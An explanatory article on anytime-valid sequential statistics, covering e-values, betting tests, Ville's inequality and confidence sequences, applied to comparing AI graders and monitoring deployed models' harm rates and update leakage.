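# Anytime-valid sequential methods for comparing graders and monitoring model metrics

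## Why do ordinary tests fail when results are checked as they arrive?

Anytime-valid sequential methods are statistical tests and interval estimates whose error guarantees hold however often someone checks the data and whenever they decide to stop. Medical statisticians faced the need for such methods decades ago, because doctors look at trial results while patients are still enrolling. People who evaluate AI systems also rarely wait for all the scores before looking at them. Model outputs arrive in a stream, and a *grader* scores each one. The grader can be a person, a classifier, a program or a language model (called a *judge*).

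Suppose a team wants to know which of two judges, A and B, is better at spotting harmful answers from a chatbot. For each answer, the team has a human verdict, the *reference label*. A judge scores 1 if it agrees with the label and 0 if it doesn't, and the *score difference* on that answer is A's score minus B's. The team works in batches of 100 answers. After each batch, it runs a standard test on everything collected so far, and it stops the first time the p-value drops below 0.05. After the seventh batch, A is ahead with p = 0.03, so the team adopts A. If the two judges are equally accurate, a team that follows this procedure will declare a winner far more than 5% of the time.

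### What a single test promises

A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the data might refute. Here the null hypothesis is that A and B are equally accurate, so the difference between their scores averages zero. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a difference at least as large as the one in the data.

Suppose exactly one of the two judges is right on a quarter of the answers. The score differences then have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.05. If the judges are equally accurate, that average falls within 1.96 standard errors of zero about 95% of the time. So after one batch of 100 answers, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if one judge leads by at least about ten percentage points. After 1,000 answers, a lead of about three points is enough.

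A *false alarm* is the rejection of a true null hypothesis (textbooks call it a type I error), and *alpha* is the probability of a false alarm that the team will allow, usually 5%. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects a false null hypothesis within a stated amount of data. If A's true advantage over B is five points, the team needs roughly 1,050 answers for 90% power, but if it is ten points, about 260 are enough. The team doesn't know the true advantage in advance, so it has a good reason to look at the results early.

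A *confidence interval* uses the same calculation to estimate the true difference as the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many repetitions, 95% of such intervals contain the true difference. The interval excludes zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05, so checking intervals repeatedly causes the same problems as checking p-values repeatedly.

All of this assumes that the number of answers was fixed in advance, but the team in the example fixed a rule for when to stop instead. Statisticians call such a rule a *stopping time* if it uses only the data already collected. "Stop after 500 answers" is a stopping time, and so is "stop when p first drops below 0.05". "Stop just before A's lead begins to shrink" is not, because following it requires knowing future results. A procedure is *anytime-valid* if its error guarantee holds at every stopping time, including one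 the team chooses after looking at the data. The ordinary p-value's guarantee holds under the 500-answer rule but not under the rule based on p.

### How looking inflates false alarms

When two judges are equally good, the lead between them fluctuates by chance. Each check gives the lead another opportunity to cross the threshold, and the team stops the first time it does. The experiment can therefore end at the seventh batch because of a lead that would have disappeared by the eighth.

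Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the size of the effect in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the probability of at least one false alarm when researchers repeat a two-sided 5% test at equally spaced points:

| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

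By the tenth batch, the false positive rate of the team's test has risen from 5% to 19%. The calculation assumes normally distributed measurements with a known variance, though Pocock reports broadly similar results for other measurements and other patterns of looking.

Ten tests on ten separate sets of data would have an even higher chance of at least one false alarm, 40%. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains that the chance is lower for repeated looks because successive looks share most of their data. The look at 1,000 answers reuses 900 from the look before, so the two results usually agree. This overlap slows the rise in the chance of a false alarm, but the chance still keeps rising with more looks.

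With no limit on the number of looks, the false-alarm probability climbs to 100%. This follows from a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. As answers accumulate, the average score difference between two equal judges shrinks towards zero, but so does the difference needed for significance. The theorem implies that the average, measured in standard errors, will eventually exceed any fixed threshold, whether 1.96 or 5, so a stricter threshold only delays the false alarm.

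A false rejection can take a long time to occur, because the largest excursions of the standardized test statistic grow like the square root of twice the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size, which is only about 2.3 at a million observations. In Pocock's figures, 81% of true null hypotheses survive ten looks, 63% survive a hundred and 47% survive a thousand, so each tenfold increase in looks eliminates roughly a fifth to a quarter of the survivors. The problem is moderate for a team that looks five times but serious for a dashboard that refreshes every minute for a year.

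Besides causing false alarms, stopping at an early win exaggerates real differences. A judge that wins after the first batch of 100 must lead by about ten points, because a smaller lead would not have stopped the experiment. If A is really three points better, a win at that stage overstates its lead more than threefold. The paper introducing *SNOOP* (2006), a program that demonstrates the effects of peeking at data, also warns that premature testing inflates estimates of effect size even when the effect is real.

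A team that has promised to adopt the wrong judge at most 5% of the time has to account for its stopping rule, because the rule affects how often the whole procedure errs. Some statisticians argue that peeking is harmless and that the fault lies with p-values, because the conclusion of a Bayesian analysis depends on the prior and the observed data, not on the stopping rule. That argument is sound within the Bayesian framework, but it doesn't limit how often the team adopts the wrong judge.

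Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that investigators had analysed results mid-trial in 33 of them. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. He also reanalysed a lymphoma trial as if its organisers had planned five analyses. At the last one, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one drug combination and 31 of 59 to the other, which gives p below 0.05. But with five analyses, keeping the overall false positive rate at 5% requires p below 0.0158 at each one, and the trial did not meet that threshold. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. His correction, a group sequential design, works only if researchers fix the number of analyses in advance.

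### A model update that passes by luck

The same mistake can let a bad model update into service. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) considers a developer who retrains a deployed model for a stated purpose, such as answering medical questions better, and wants to show that its behaviour changed nowhere else. Regulators have some interest in this. The EU AI Act exempts certain changes from re-assessment if the original assessment covered them, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets device makers specify modifications in advance.

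In Usama and Qadir's scheme, the developer commits before training to a region of inputs where the update is allowed to change the model's behavior. The developer does this by publishing a hash of the region's definition (a digital fingerprint that would expose any later edit). After training, the old and new models process the same traffic. The update's *leakage* is the share of queries outside the region on which the two models decide differently. Measuring it takes no human labels because it only compares the models with each other. A certificate then states that leakage is at most some limit, with a stated probability of error.

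Accuracy figures can miss this kind of change. When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, on medical questions, the model changed 9.9% of its decisions *outside* medicine. Its accuracy there rose by 1.1 points, so a check on accuracy alone would not have flagged a problem.

The null hypothesis is that the update leaks too much, and rejecting it means issuing a certificate. A false alarm therefore means certifying an update that leaks too much.

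Usama and Qadir tested how monitoring affects such certificates by simulating streams of 20,000 queries in which each query leaks independently with a fixed probability. They set the leakage limit at 2% and alpha at 5%, ran 2,000 streams for each true leakage rate, checked every five queries and stopped at the first check that certified the update. They recomputed the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard upper confidence bound for a proportion, at every check, and compared it with the same bound computed once at the end and with two anytime-valid methods. The first is a *confidence sequence*, a sequence of intervals that, with probability at least 1 minus alpha, all contain their targets. The second is a sequential test built for the single limit of 2%. Both use a running measure of evidence called an e-process. The table gives the share of streams that ended in a certificate.

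| True leakage | Standard bound, checked once | Standard bound, every 5 queries | Confidence sequence | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (deserves a certificate) | 100% | 100% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| 2% (exactly at the limit) | 4.4% | 33.2% | 0.05% | 3.3% |
| 2.5% (over the limit) | 0% | 5.9% | 0% | 1.3% |

The bound has an error rate of 4.4% when computed once, consistent with its guarantee, but recomputing it as the data arrive leads to certifying a third of the updates that are exactly at the limit.

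The Clopper–Pearson bound first drops below 2% after 150 queries with no leaks. An update with 2% leakage has about a 4.8% chance of producing no leaks in 150 queries, so the earliest possible certification uses nearly all of the 5% error allowance. By query 240 an update can pass with one leak, and later with two, and each added chance to pass lets through more updates that happened to start well.

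The monitored bound certifies 5.9% of updates that leak 2.5%, whereas a single check at the end certified none. At least half of these mistaken certificates came within the first 240 queries. These errors are more serious than those at exactly 2%, where an update only just fails to deserve its certificate. The streams were simulated with a constant leakage rate, the most favourable conditions for a standard bound, so the messiness of real traffic is no reason to dismiss the inflation.

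The two anytime-valid methods perform differently because their guarantees differ. The confidence sequence covers every possible limit at once, which makes it more cautious. It issued one false certificate in 2,000 streams, but it also failed to certify about 9% of the acceptable updates at 1.5%. The sequential test uses its whole error allowance on the one limit declared in advance.

### Where the remedy came from

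The main mathematical idea dates from 1939, when the French mathematician Jean Ville proved a result about gambling. A player who starts with one unit in a fair game, and cannot go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* holding 20 units, however long the game lasts. An ordinary p-value has no such guarantee across repeated checks of the results. Abraham Wald came to sequential testing through more practical work in the wartime United States. His sequential probability ratio test compares how probable the data are under two rival hypotheses and stops once the ratio is high or low enough. *Sequential Analysis* recounts that the test reduced the number of observations needed so much that the National Defense Research Committee had him submit it in 1943 as a restricted report. He published it in 1945.

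Medicine recognised the problem before it adopted the general solution, confidence sequences. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit that two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with explaining the problem to doctors, and date regulators' endorsement of corrected interim analyses to 1998. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins had introduced confidence sequences in 1967, and Robbins and his co-authors developed them over the following decade. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, trace part of the much later revival of interest to work on multi-armed bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and needs to know when it has found the best one. Online experiments also renewed interest, because checking a running comparison takes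 one click. The field grew quickly from about 2018, and in 2021 Howard and colleagues published confidence sequences that need no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution and still narrow towards zero width.

### Two tasks for graders and metrics

A team comparing two graders usually wants to know which is better and by how much, and to stop as soon as the answer is clear, because reference labels cost money. It needs an interval for the average score difference that is valid whenever the team stops. The interval should also stay valid if the material changes, since the outputs in week three may be harder than those in week one. Choe and Ramdas study the same problem with forecasters, where two sources predict the same events, each prediction is scored, and nobody has a credible model of how the events come about.

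Monitoring a safety metric after deployment, such as the share of harmful answers, has no natural end. The null hypothesis that the rate is acceptable may stay true for years, and the test has to avoid false alarms throughout. A fresh 5% test every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A rolling z-test on judge scores, which applies a fixed threshold to each new window of data, has the same weakness. The monitor needs a limit on false alarms that holds for as long as it runs. It also needs to detect quickly when the metric gets worse, even after a long stretch of good results, which can make an accumulating test slow to respond.

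## How does a betting test stay valid whenever one stops?

A betting test's limit on false alarms holds however long the test runs. The team starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable to the team if the hypothesis were true. The money it holds at any moment is its *wealth*. If the null hypothesis is true, the team cannot expect to profit, however it decides when to stop, so a large wealth is evidence against the hypothesis.

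### A bet against a 2% harm rate

Suppose a team wants to know whether more than 2% of a chatbot's outputs are harmful. Its null hypothesis is that every output has at most a 2% chance of being harmful, whatever came before it. A grader marks each output x = 1 if it is harmful and x = 0 if it isn't, and the team multiplies its wealth by

1 + 10(x − 0.02).

A harmful output therefore multiplies wealth by 10.8, and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.8. If the harm rate is exactly 2%, the expected factor is 0.02 × 10.8 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.216 + 0.784 = 1, so the bet is fair. The expected factor falls to 0.9 at a harm rate of 1%, so the team loses on average, and rises to 1.3 at a rate of 5%.

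With alpha at 5%, the team rejects the null hypothesis when its wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. One harmful output isn't enough. If exactly one of the first eight outputs is harmful and the ninth is too, wealth reaches 10.8² × 0.8⁷ = 24.5, and the team rejects. If the second harmful output comes tenth instead, the extra harmless output leaves wealth at 19.6. The team then needs a third harmful output, which is enough if it arrives by position 21.

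The number 10 is the size of the bet. The team may use everything it has learned so far to change the size from one output to the next, but the bet has to be *predictable*, meaning that the team fixes it before seeing the next outcome. Against this null hypothesis, the size can be anything from 0 to 50. Above 50, a harmless output would push wealth below zero. At exactly 50, one harmless output reduces wealth to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) calls this "betting the farm" and advises against it. Any predictable choice in the range keeps the guarantee, and the next section covers how to choose a good one.

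### Why no stopping rule can beat the bet

An *e-value* is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every possibility the null hypothesis allows (here, every harm rate up to 2%). The factor for a single output is an e-value, and so is the team's wealth after any fixed number of outputs.

Wealth also has the stronger property that, given everything that has happened so far, its expected value after the next output is at most its current value. A process with this property is called a *supermartingale*. If a supermartingale is nonnegative and starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha. This is *Ville's inequality*, the general form of the 1939 gambling result.

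1. Let the team stop betting the first time its wealth reaches 1/alpha, and keep what it has. From then on every factor is 1, so the stopped wealth is still a nonnegative supermartingale. Its expected value after n outputs is at most 1.
2. Let p be the probability that wealth reaches 1/alpha somewhere in the first n outputs. Whenever this happens, the stopped wealth after n outputs is at least 1/alpha. Because stopped wealth is never negative, its expected value is at least p × 1/alpha.
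3. So p/alpha is at most 1, and p is at most alpha. This holds for every n. As n grows, p rises towards the probability of ever reaching 1/alpha, which therefore can't exceed alpha either.

The standardized lead between two equal judges eventually crosses every threshold, but wealth may not, because the few runs in which it reaches 20 must be balanced by many in which the team loses most of its stake.

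The true false-alarm rate can be well below alpha because wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. Two harmful outputs at the start, for example, would take it to 116.6. If outputs are independent and the harm rate is exactly 2%, the chance that this bet ever reaches 20 is about 2% rather than 5%. Overshoot, which Ramdas and colleagues describe as a second-order effect in practice, is larger here because harmful outputs are rare and each one raises wealth so much.

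A team may also stop for reasons unrelated to the threshold. If the labelling budget runs out when wealth is 12, then 12 is a valid e-value. Wealth built from predictable bets is always an *e-process*, which is a process whose value at every stopping time is an e-value.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) point out in *E-values as statistical evidence* that a sequence of e-values need not be an e-process, because someone could stop at whichever value is largest. Suppose the team gives each output a score of 50 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and never multiplies the scores. At a 2% harm rate, each score has an expected value of 1, so each is an e-value. But a team that stops at the first harmful output is certain to end with a score of 50. Multiplying the scores prevents this, since any earlier harmless output would already have reduced the wealth to zero.

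Some e-processes combine several games. The null hypothesis that the order of the observations carries no information, for instance, allows so many distributions that no bet on the raw observations can be fair under all of them and still make money. Ramdas and colleagues explain that one can instead play a separate game against each distribution the null hypothesis allows, all on the same data, and report the smallest wealth. If the null hypothesis is true, the reported value never exceeds the wealth in the game against the true distribution, so Ville's inequality still applies.

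### P-values and intervals from wealth

The *anytime-valid p-value* is 1 divided by the highest wealth so far. In the example, it drops to 1/24.5 = 0.041 at the ninth output. If the null hypothesis is true, it has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 0.05 or below, by Ville's inequality, so the team can check it after every output.

This p-value never rises, even when wealth falls. If wealth drops from 24.5 to 3 over the following outputs, the rejection stands and the p-value is still 0.041. But a team that keeps betting continues with a wealth of 3, because the peak is not an e-value. An e-value's expected value under the null hypothesis can be at most 1. Wealth starts at 1, so its running maximum is never below 1 and is sometimes above it, which makes the maximum's expected value greater than 1.

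The same test can produce an interval for the harm rate. The team runs a separate game against every candidate rate m, not just 2%. Each game multiplies wealth by 1 + 10(x − m), but high values of m need a smaller bet because a bet of 10 could push wealth below zero. At each point, the interval consists of the candidates whose wealth has never reached 20. The team excludes the true rate only if wealth in that rate's game reaches 20, and the probability that this ever happens is at most 5%. So with probability at least 95%, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate. A sequence with this property is called a confidence sequence.

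After the nine outputs in the example, the wealth in every game against a rate below about 2.2% has reached 20, so the interval runs from 2.2% upwards. The observed rate is 22%, or two harmful outputs in nine, so the interval is very wide, as expected with so few outputs. To get an upper limit too, the team also has to bet that harmful outputs are rarer than m. It then splits alpha between the two directions and rejects a candidate when either wealth reaches 40. Choe and Ramdas use the same split to compare two forecasters. Their interval for the difference in scores excludes zero when one of two opposing e-processes crosses 40.

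The team can exclude a candidate value permanently only if the true rate stays the same. If the rate drifts, a value that was wrong in the first week may be right in the tenth. The target then has to be something like the average rate so far, and the intervals have to track that average as it changes.

### Combining e-values

If two analysts test the same null hypothesis on the same outputs with different bets, and one ends with an e-value of 30 and the other with 4, the average, 17, is also an e-value. This holds however strongly the two results depend on each other, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. The weights can be unequal, as long as the analysts choose them without looking at the data. A team that can't decide between two bet sizes can therefore put half its stake on each.

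The analysts can't multiply their results to get 120, because that would count the same outputs twice. In the harm-rate example, the factor for one output has an expected value of 1 at a 2% rate, but its square has an expected value of 0.02 × 116.64 + 0.98 × 0.64, which is almost 3.

E-values from successive studies can be multiplied if each study uses fresh data. Suppose one week's outputs give an e-value of 5. Encouraged, the team collects another week's outputs and gets 4.5 from those alone. The product is 22.5, so the team can reject at the 5% level. The team may decide whether to run the second study, and how to design it, after seeing the first, as long as the second e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given the first result.

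Ordinary p-values don't stay valid whenever one stops. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients that ends with a p-value of 0.1, after which the researchers' boss offers to pay for 30 more. The standard ways of combining two p-values don't apply here, because they assume that the second trial would have taken place whatever the first one found. In a variation, the boss hears only that the result is promising and orders the extension, then learns the actual p-value and cancels it. The trial ends with 50 patients as planned, but the p-value is still invalid because a different result would have led to a trial of 80.

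Researchers sometimes compute one e-value for a whole batch instead of updating it after each output. They can still decide after each batch whether to collect another, but they can't stop mid-batch, because the e-value doesn't exist until the batch is complete.

Clinical statisticians independently arrived at much the same arithmetic. In an adaptive trial, researchers can redesign later stages based on earlier results if they keep the remaining probability of a false alarm within a limit. Brannath and Fischer (2026) show in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that this limit equals wealth times alpha. Suppose a team has a wealth of 12 and money for one last batch. Since 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, it may stake everything on an ordinary fixed-size test of that batch with a false-alarm probability of 60%. A rejection multiplies wealth by 1/0.6, bringing it to exactly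 20, while any other result leaves nothing. The team makes the best possible use of its remaining error allowance but gives up the option of continuing.

### What breaks the guarantee

The test stays valid only if the analyst places each bet before knowing its outcome. Suppose an analyst looks at each grade first, then records a bet of 10 on the harmful outputs and a bet of 0 on the harmless ones. At a 2% harm rate, the expected factor becomes 0.02 × 10.8 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.196. Wealth never falls, and the second harmful output takes it past 20, so a false alarm is certain eventually.

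Few people would do this openly, but it is easy to do something similar by running many betting strategies on the same data and reporting the most profitable one. Ramdas and colleagues call this "e-hacking" and don't claim that e-values prevent it. On the nine outputs in the example, a bet of 3 gives a wealth of 10.1, a bet of 10 gives 24.5 and a bet of 30 gives 1.5. A team that sees these results and then reports only the 24.5 has no guarantee. If it had divided its stake equally between the three bets in advance, it would hold 12.0.

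Dropping observations does similar damage when the reason for dropping them is related to the outcome. Suppose reviewers discard half of the harmless outputs as uninformative. A true harm rate of 2% becomes 3.9% among the remaining outputs, and the expected factor rises to about 1.19. A team may skip an output if it decides to before anyone knows the grade, since that is the same as betting 0 on it.

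A team can safely change the null hypothesis midway only to a stricter one. It can use wealth built up against "at most 2%" as evidence against "at most 1%", because any chatbot that satisfies the stricter claim also satisfies the looser one. If the team bets against a 1% limit and then loosens it to 2%, it can't carry over its wealth, because the old bets could gain wealth on average even when the chatbot meets the new limit. At a true rate of 2%, each output would multiply wealth by 1.1 on average, giving an expected wealth of 117 after 50 outputs.

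Changing the definition of harm also changes the null hypothesis. The team can start again with a new stake of 1, or it can keep multiplying the current stake and test the claim that the harm rate was at most 2% under both the old and new definitions. Rejecting that combined claim means only that the rate exceeded 2% under at least one definition.

Stopping on information outside the recorded history can keep the final wealth from being an e-value. The history is whatever the team has officially observed when it bets and stops. Suppose someone on the team sees a user's complaint about an output that the grader hasn't reached yet. If the next output is harmless, they stop now with a wealth of 1, and if it is harmful, they wait and stop with 10.8. Their expected wealth at a 2% harm rate is 1.196, so the final value is not an e-value, and multiplying it into the next study would carry the error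 forward. A rejection at 20 is still sound because Ville's inequality limits the probability that wealth *ever* reaches 20, and that limit holds no matter how the team chooses when to stop.

Using the complaint to choose the size of the next bet would be worse, because then even the threshold of 20 loses its guarantee. The team can use outside information in its bets only if the null hypothesis still holds for someone who has that information. It can therefore usually use news about the budget, but not a preview of the next output.

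### How to read a large e-value

An e-value of 20 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1 in 20 chance of being true. That chance is a *posterior probability*, which also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was before the data came in, and the test doesn't use that information. Suppose a company tests 1,000 models, of which 990 meet the 2% limit and 10 don't. Tests with alpha at 5% may reject up to about 50 of the good models, so most of the rejections could be mistaken even if the tests catch all 10 bad ones.

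*Bayes factors* resemble e-values more closely. A Bayes factor is the number by which the data multiply the prior odds of one hypothesis against another. The Bayes factor against a null hypothesis is an e-value if the null specifies a single distribution. When the null allows several, the Bayes factor's expected value under the null is 1 only on average over the prior on those distributions, so it generally isn't an e-value.

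For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that the harm rate is either 0.5% or 2%, with equal prior weight, and the alternative is 10%. The average probability of a harmful output under the null is then 1.25%. A harmful output has a Bayes factor of 0.1/0.0125 = 8, and a harmless one has a Bayes factor of about 0.91. If the true rate is 2%, the expected Bayes factor is 1.05, so a bettor who received these payoffs would have a small edge even though the null hypothesis was true.

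A *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the data are under two specific hypotheses. It is an e-value when the null hypothesis is in the denominator. The harm-rate bet is a likelihood ratio because its multipliers, 10.8 and 0.8, equal 0.216/0.02 and 0.784/0.98. It therefore compares a harm rate of 21.6% with one of 2%. But the team never claimed that the rate was 21.6%, and a wealth of 24.5 is no reason to believe that it is.

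Chugg and colleagues give another example, in which researchers test a random number generator by trying to compress its output with the zip program. If zip saves ten bits, the e-value against true randomness is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This is strong evidence that the generator is flawed, but it is no evidence that the bits came from the odd distribution that corresponds to zip's compression method.

Statisticians disagree about whether the size of an e-value can measure evidence in its own right. Chugg and colleagues argue that it can. They check e-values against 21 criteria that different schools of statistics have proposed for a measure of evidence, and find that e-values combine many of the strengths of p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors. Their main concession is that the amount of evidence depends on the bettor as well as the data. The same nine outputs gave e-values of 1.5, 10.1 or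 24.5 above. They reply that analysts also choose among p-values and priors.

Koning (2026), in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, treats the e-value as an ordinary test on a different scale. A test at the 5% level has two outcomes, which we can label 0 for "don't reject" and 20 for "reject". If the test is valid, the expected label is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so the label is an e-value. A general e-value allows more than two outcomes, and Koning reads a value of e as a rejection at level 1/e. On this view, reporting only whether the final wealth reached 20 loses information.

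This reading comes with a guarantee even if the team chooses the level after seeing the result. The guarantee counts a false rejection at level alpha as an error of size 1/alpha, so a false claim at the 1% level is five times as serious as one at the 5% level. Brannath and Fischer explain why the expected size of the error is then at most 1 for e-values. With ordinary p-values, the expected error is infinite if the team always announces a rejection at exactly the p-value it finds.

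The disagreement matters in practice for moderate e-values. *E-values* (2019) grades them on a scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised for Bayes factors. Koning objects to a textbook that uses Jeffreys's rule of thumb to treat an e-value of 3.16 as similar to a rejection at the 5% level, and says it is a rejection at the 32% level. Koning's reading is safer for someone monitoring a stream of outputs. In the harm-rate example, a single harmful output among the first six takes wealth past 3.16, and this alone happens 11% of the time when the harm rate is an acceptable 2%.

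Both sides agree that a small e-value is not, in general, evidence for the null hypothesis. Suppose 5 of the first 100 outputs are harmful, a rate two and a half times the limit, and the team has not already stopped. With a bet of 10, its wealth is about 0.0001, because wealth grows in the long run under that bet only if more than about 8.6% of outputs are harmful. With a bet of 2, its wealth after the same outputs would be 4.7.

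## What is guaranteed when nothing is assumed but bounded scores?

The bet on harmful outputs used scores of 0 and 1, but it also works when a judge gives partial scores, such as 0.3 for a mildly harmful answer. If the mean score is 0.02, the multiplier 1 + 10(x − 0.02) has an expected value of 1 for any distribution of scores x between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee *distribution-free*.

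The team doesn't have to know the scores' variance or assume that they are normally distributed, and it often doesn't have to assume that they are independent. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) assumes only that every score lies between 0 and 1 and that its expected value, given all the earlier scores, stays the same. The paper compares this to a game against an adversary who sees the team's next bet before choosing the distribution of the next score. The adversary can make the scores nearly constant one day and erratic the next, and the bets stay fair as long as that expected value doesn't change. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2021) allows the mean to change and estimates its average so far.

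### What the team still has to get right

The team must fix the range of the scores before it sees any. Suppose it bets that scores average less than 0.5, using the multiplier 1 − 1.9(x − 0.5). A score of 1 reduces wealth to 5% of its value, but a score of 1.5 would make wealth negative, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply. The team can't use the largest score so far as the upper limit, because a larger one may still come. The difference between two scores in [0, 1] runs from −1 to 1, so the team rescales it to (difference + 1)/2, then doubles the width of the resulting interval to return to the original scale. Severity weights can make the range much wider, as a later section explains.

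The team also needs to define its target and sample in a way that matches it. If reviewers grade only the outputs that users complained about, the intervals describe the harm rate among those outputs. To estimate the harm rate across all traffic, the team has to grade a random sample of it, or at least know each output's selection probability so it can reweight the scores.

When prompts repeat, a valid interval can cover the wrong quantity. Suppose every prompt arrives ten times in a row, and the model and grader give the same result each time. The first score then determines the next nine. Howard and colleagues' intervals still cover the average of the expected scores given the past, but nine tenths of those expected scores are results the team already has. The sample average is therefore only a tenth as far from this target as it is from the harm rate across prompts, so an interval of ±0.02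 for the target corresponds to ±0.2 for the harm rate. Counting each prompt once avoids the problem.

### Why the scores need some limit

Suppose a team wants an upper limit on the average cost of a request, and each of the first 1,000 requests cost one cent. Perhaps one request in 100,000 sets off a loop of tool calls that costs $10,000. The true average would then be 11 cents, but the team would have a 99% chance of seeing no such request among the first 1,000. If its method gives an upper limit below 11 cents on these data, the method would be wrong 99% of the time. If the rare request costs $1 million instead, the average is about $10, and the data look the same. Without a known maximum cost per request, the team can't safely rely on any finite upper limit.

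Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that if a test of a mean keeps its false-alarm probability at or below 5% for every distribution with a finite mean, its power is also at most 5%, whatever the true distribution. The team could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in twenty. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, give the version for intervals, which is that no method can guarantee a bounded confidence interval for the mean without some restriction on the distribution. Sequential sampling does not avoid this limit, because the theorem already allows for it as stated by Chen (2023) in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*.

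When scores have no known bounds, a tiny change in the distribution, too rare to show up in the data, can move the mean arbitrarily far. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) shows that a useful test against a particular alternative exists exactly when that alternative is not a limit of mixtures of distributions that the null hypothesis allows. A known range is one way to meet this condition. If no request can cost more than $1, an event with probability 1 in 100,000 adds at most a thousandth of a cent to the average.

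### Hoeffding: allow for the largest possible variance

The oldest of the three main constructions uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For a score x between 0 and 1 with mean m, and any number λ (the size of the bet),

exp(λ(x − m) − λ²/8)

has an expected value of at most 1. It is therefore an e-value, and the team can multiply these factors over successive scores to build up wealth. With a positive λ, the first term makes money when scores exceed m. The second term, λ²/8, is a charge that the team pays on every output. It covers the largest variance that a score in [0, 1] can have, which is 1/4, when half the scores are 0 and half are 1.

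With a single fixed λ, the interval never narrows to zero. Wealth reaches 1/alpha when the sum of the differences x − m exceeds log(1/alpha)/λ + λt/8, where t is the number of scores and log is the natural logarithm. Dividing by t gives a margin around the average that settles at λ/8. Howard and colleagues avoid this by spreading the starting stake over many values of λ, positive and negative, in the proportions of a normal distribution. The combined wealth gives a confidence sequence with a simple formula:

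average ± (1/t) × √[(t/4 + ρ) × log((t/4 + ρ) / (alpha² × ρ))]

The team chooses ρ in advance to set the sample size at which the confidence sequence is tightest. At alpha = 5%, the best ρ is about 1/33 of the planned sample size. The margin isn't very sensitive to this choice. After 1,000 scores, it is 0.048 if the team tuned ρ for 1,000 scores and 0.051 if the team tuned ρ for 100.

### Empirical Bernstein: pay for the variance in the data

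Most safety metrics have a variance far below 1/4. If 1% of outputs are harmful, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so Hoeffding's charge is about 25 times larger than it needs to be. An *empirical Bernstein* method bases the charge on the scores themselves. Its factor is

exp(λ(x − m) − c(λ) × (x − x̂)²), with c(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ,

where λ is at least 0 and below 1, and x̂ is a prediction of the next score from past data, such as the average so far. For small λ, c(λ) is about λ²/2. If the prediction is 0.01 and the output is harmless, the squared error is 0.0001 and the team pays almost nothing. It pays a substantial charge only on the rare harmful output.

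The factor is an e-value for the following reason.

1. For every number y of at least −1, exp(λy − c(λ)y²) is at most 1 + λy. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas take this inequality from earlier work by Fan and colleagues.
2. Set y = x − x̂, which can't be below −1 because both numbers lie in [0, 1]. The factor is then at most (1 + λ(x − x̂)) × exp(λ(x̂ − m)).
3. If the mean of x is m, the expected value of that bound is (1 + λ(m − x̂)) × exp(−λ(m − x̂)). This is at most 1, because 1 + z never exceeds exp(z).

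The argument holds for any prediction, so a poor one makes the interval wider but not invalid. The prediction could come from a trend, a weekly pattern or another model.

When λ varies from one output to the next, the resulting confidence sequence is

Σλᵢxᵢ / Σλᵢ ± [log(2/alpha) + Σc(λᵢ)(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²] / Σλᵢ,

where Σ means the sum over the scores so far. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call this a "predictable plug-in" interval, because each λ uses estimates from earlier scores only.

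Howard and colleagues use the ordinary unweighted average instead. Their explicit 95% formula for scores in [0, 1] is

average ± [1.7√(V(log log 2V + 3.8)) + 3.4 log log 2V + 13] / t,

where V is the sum of the squared gaps between each score and the average of the scores before it, or 1 if that sum is smaller. The constant 13 makes the formula loose while harmful outputs are still few. The same theorem gives tighter intervals with boundaries that a computer solves numerically, and the paper recommends explicit formulas of this kind only when simplicity is vital.

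### Betting: play an exactly fair game

The third construction is the bet from the previous section, applied to every candidate mean m:

1 + λ(x − m), with λ between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m.

The wealth grows when λ is positive and scores exceed m, or when λ is negative and scores fall below m. At m = 0.02, λ can range from about −1.02 to 50.

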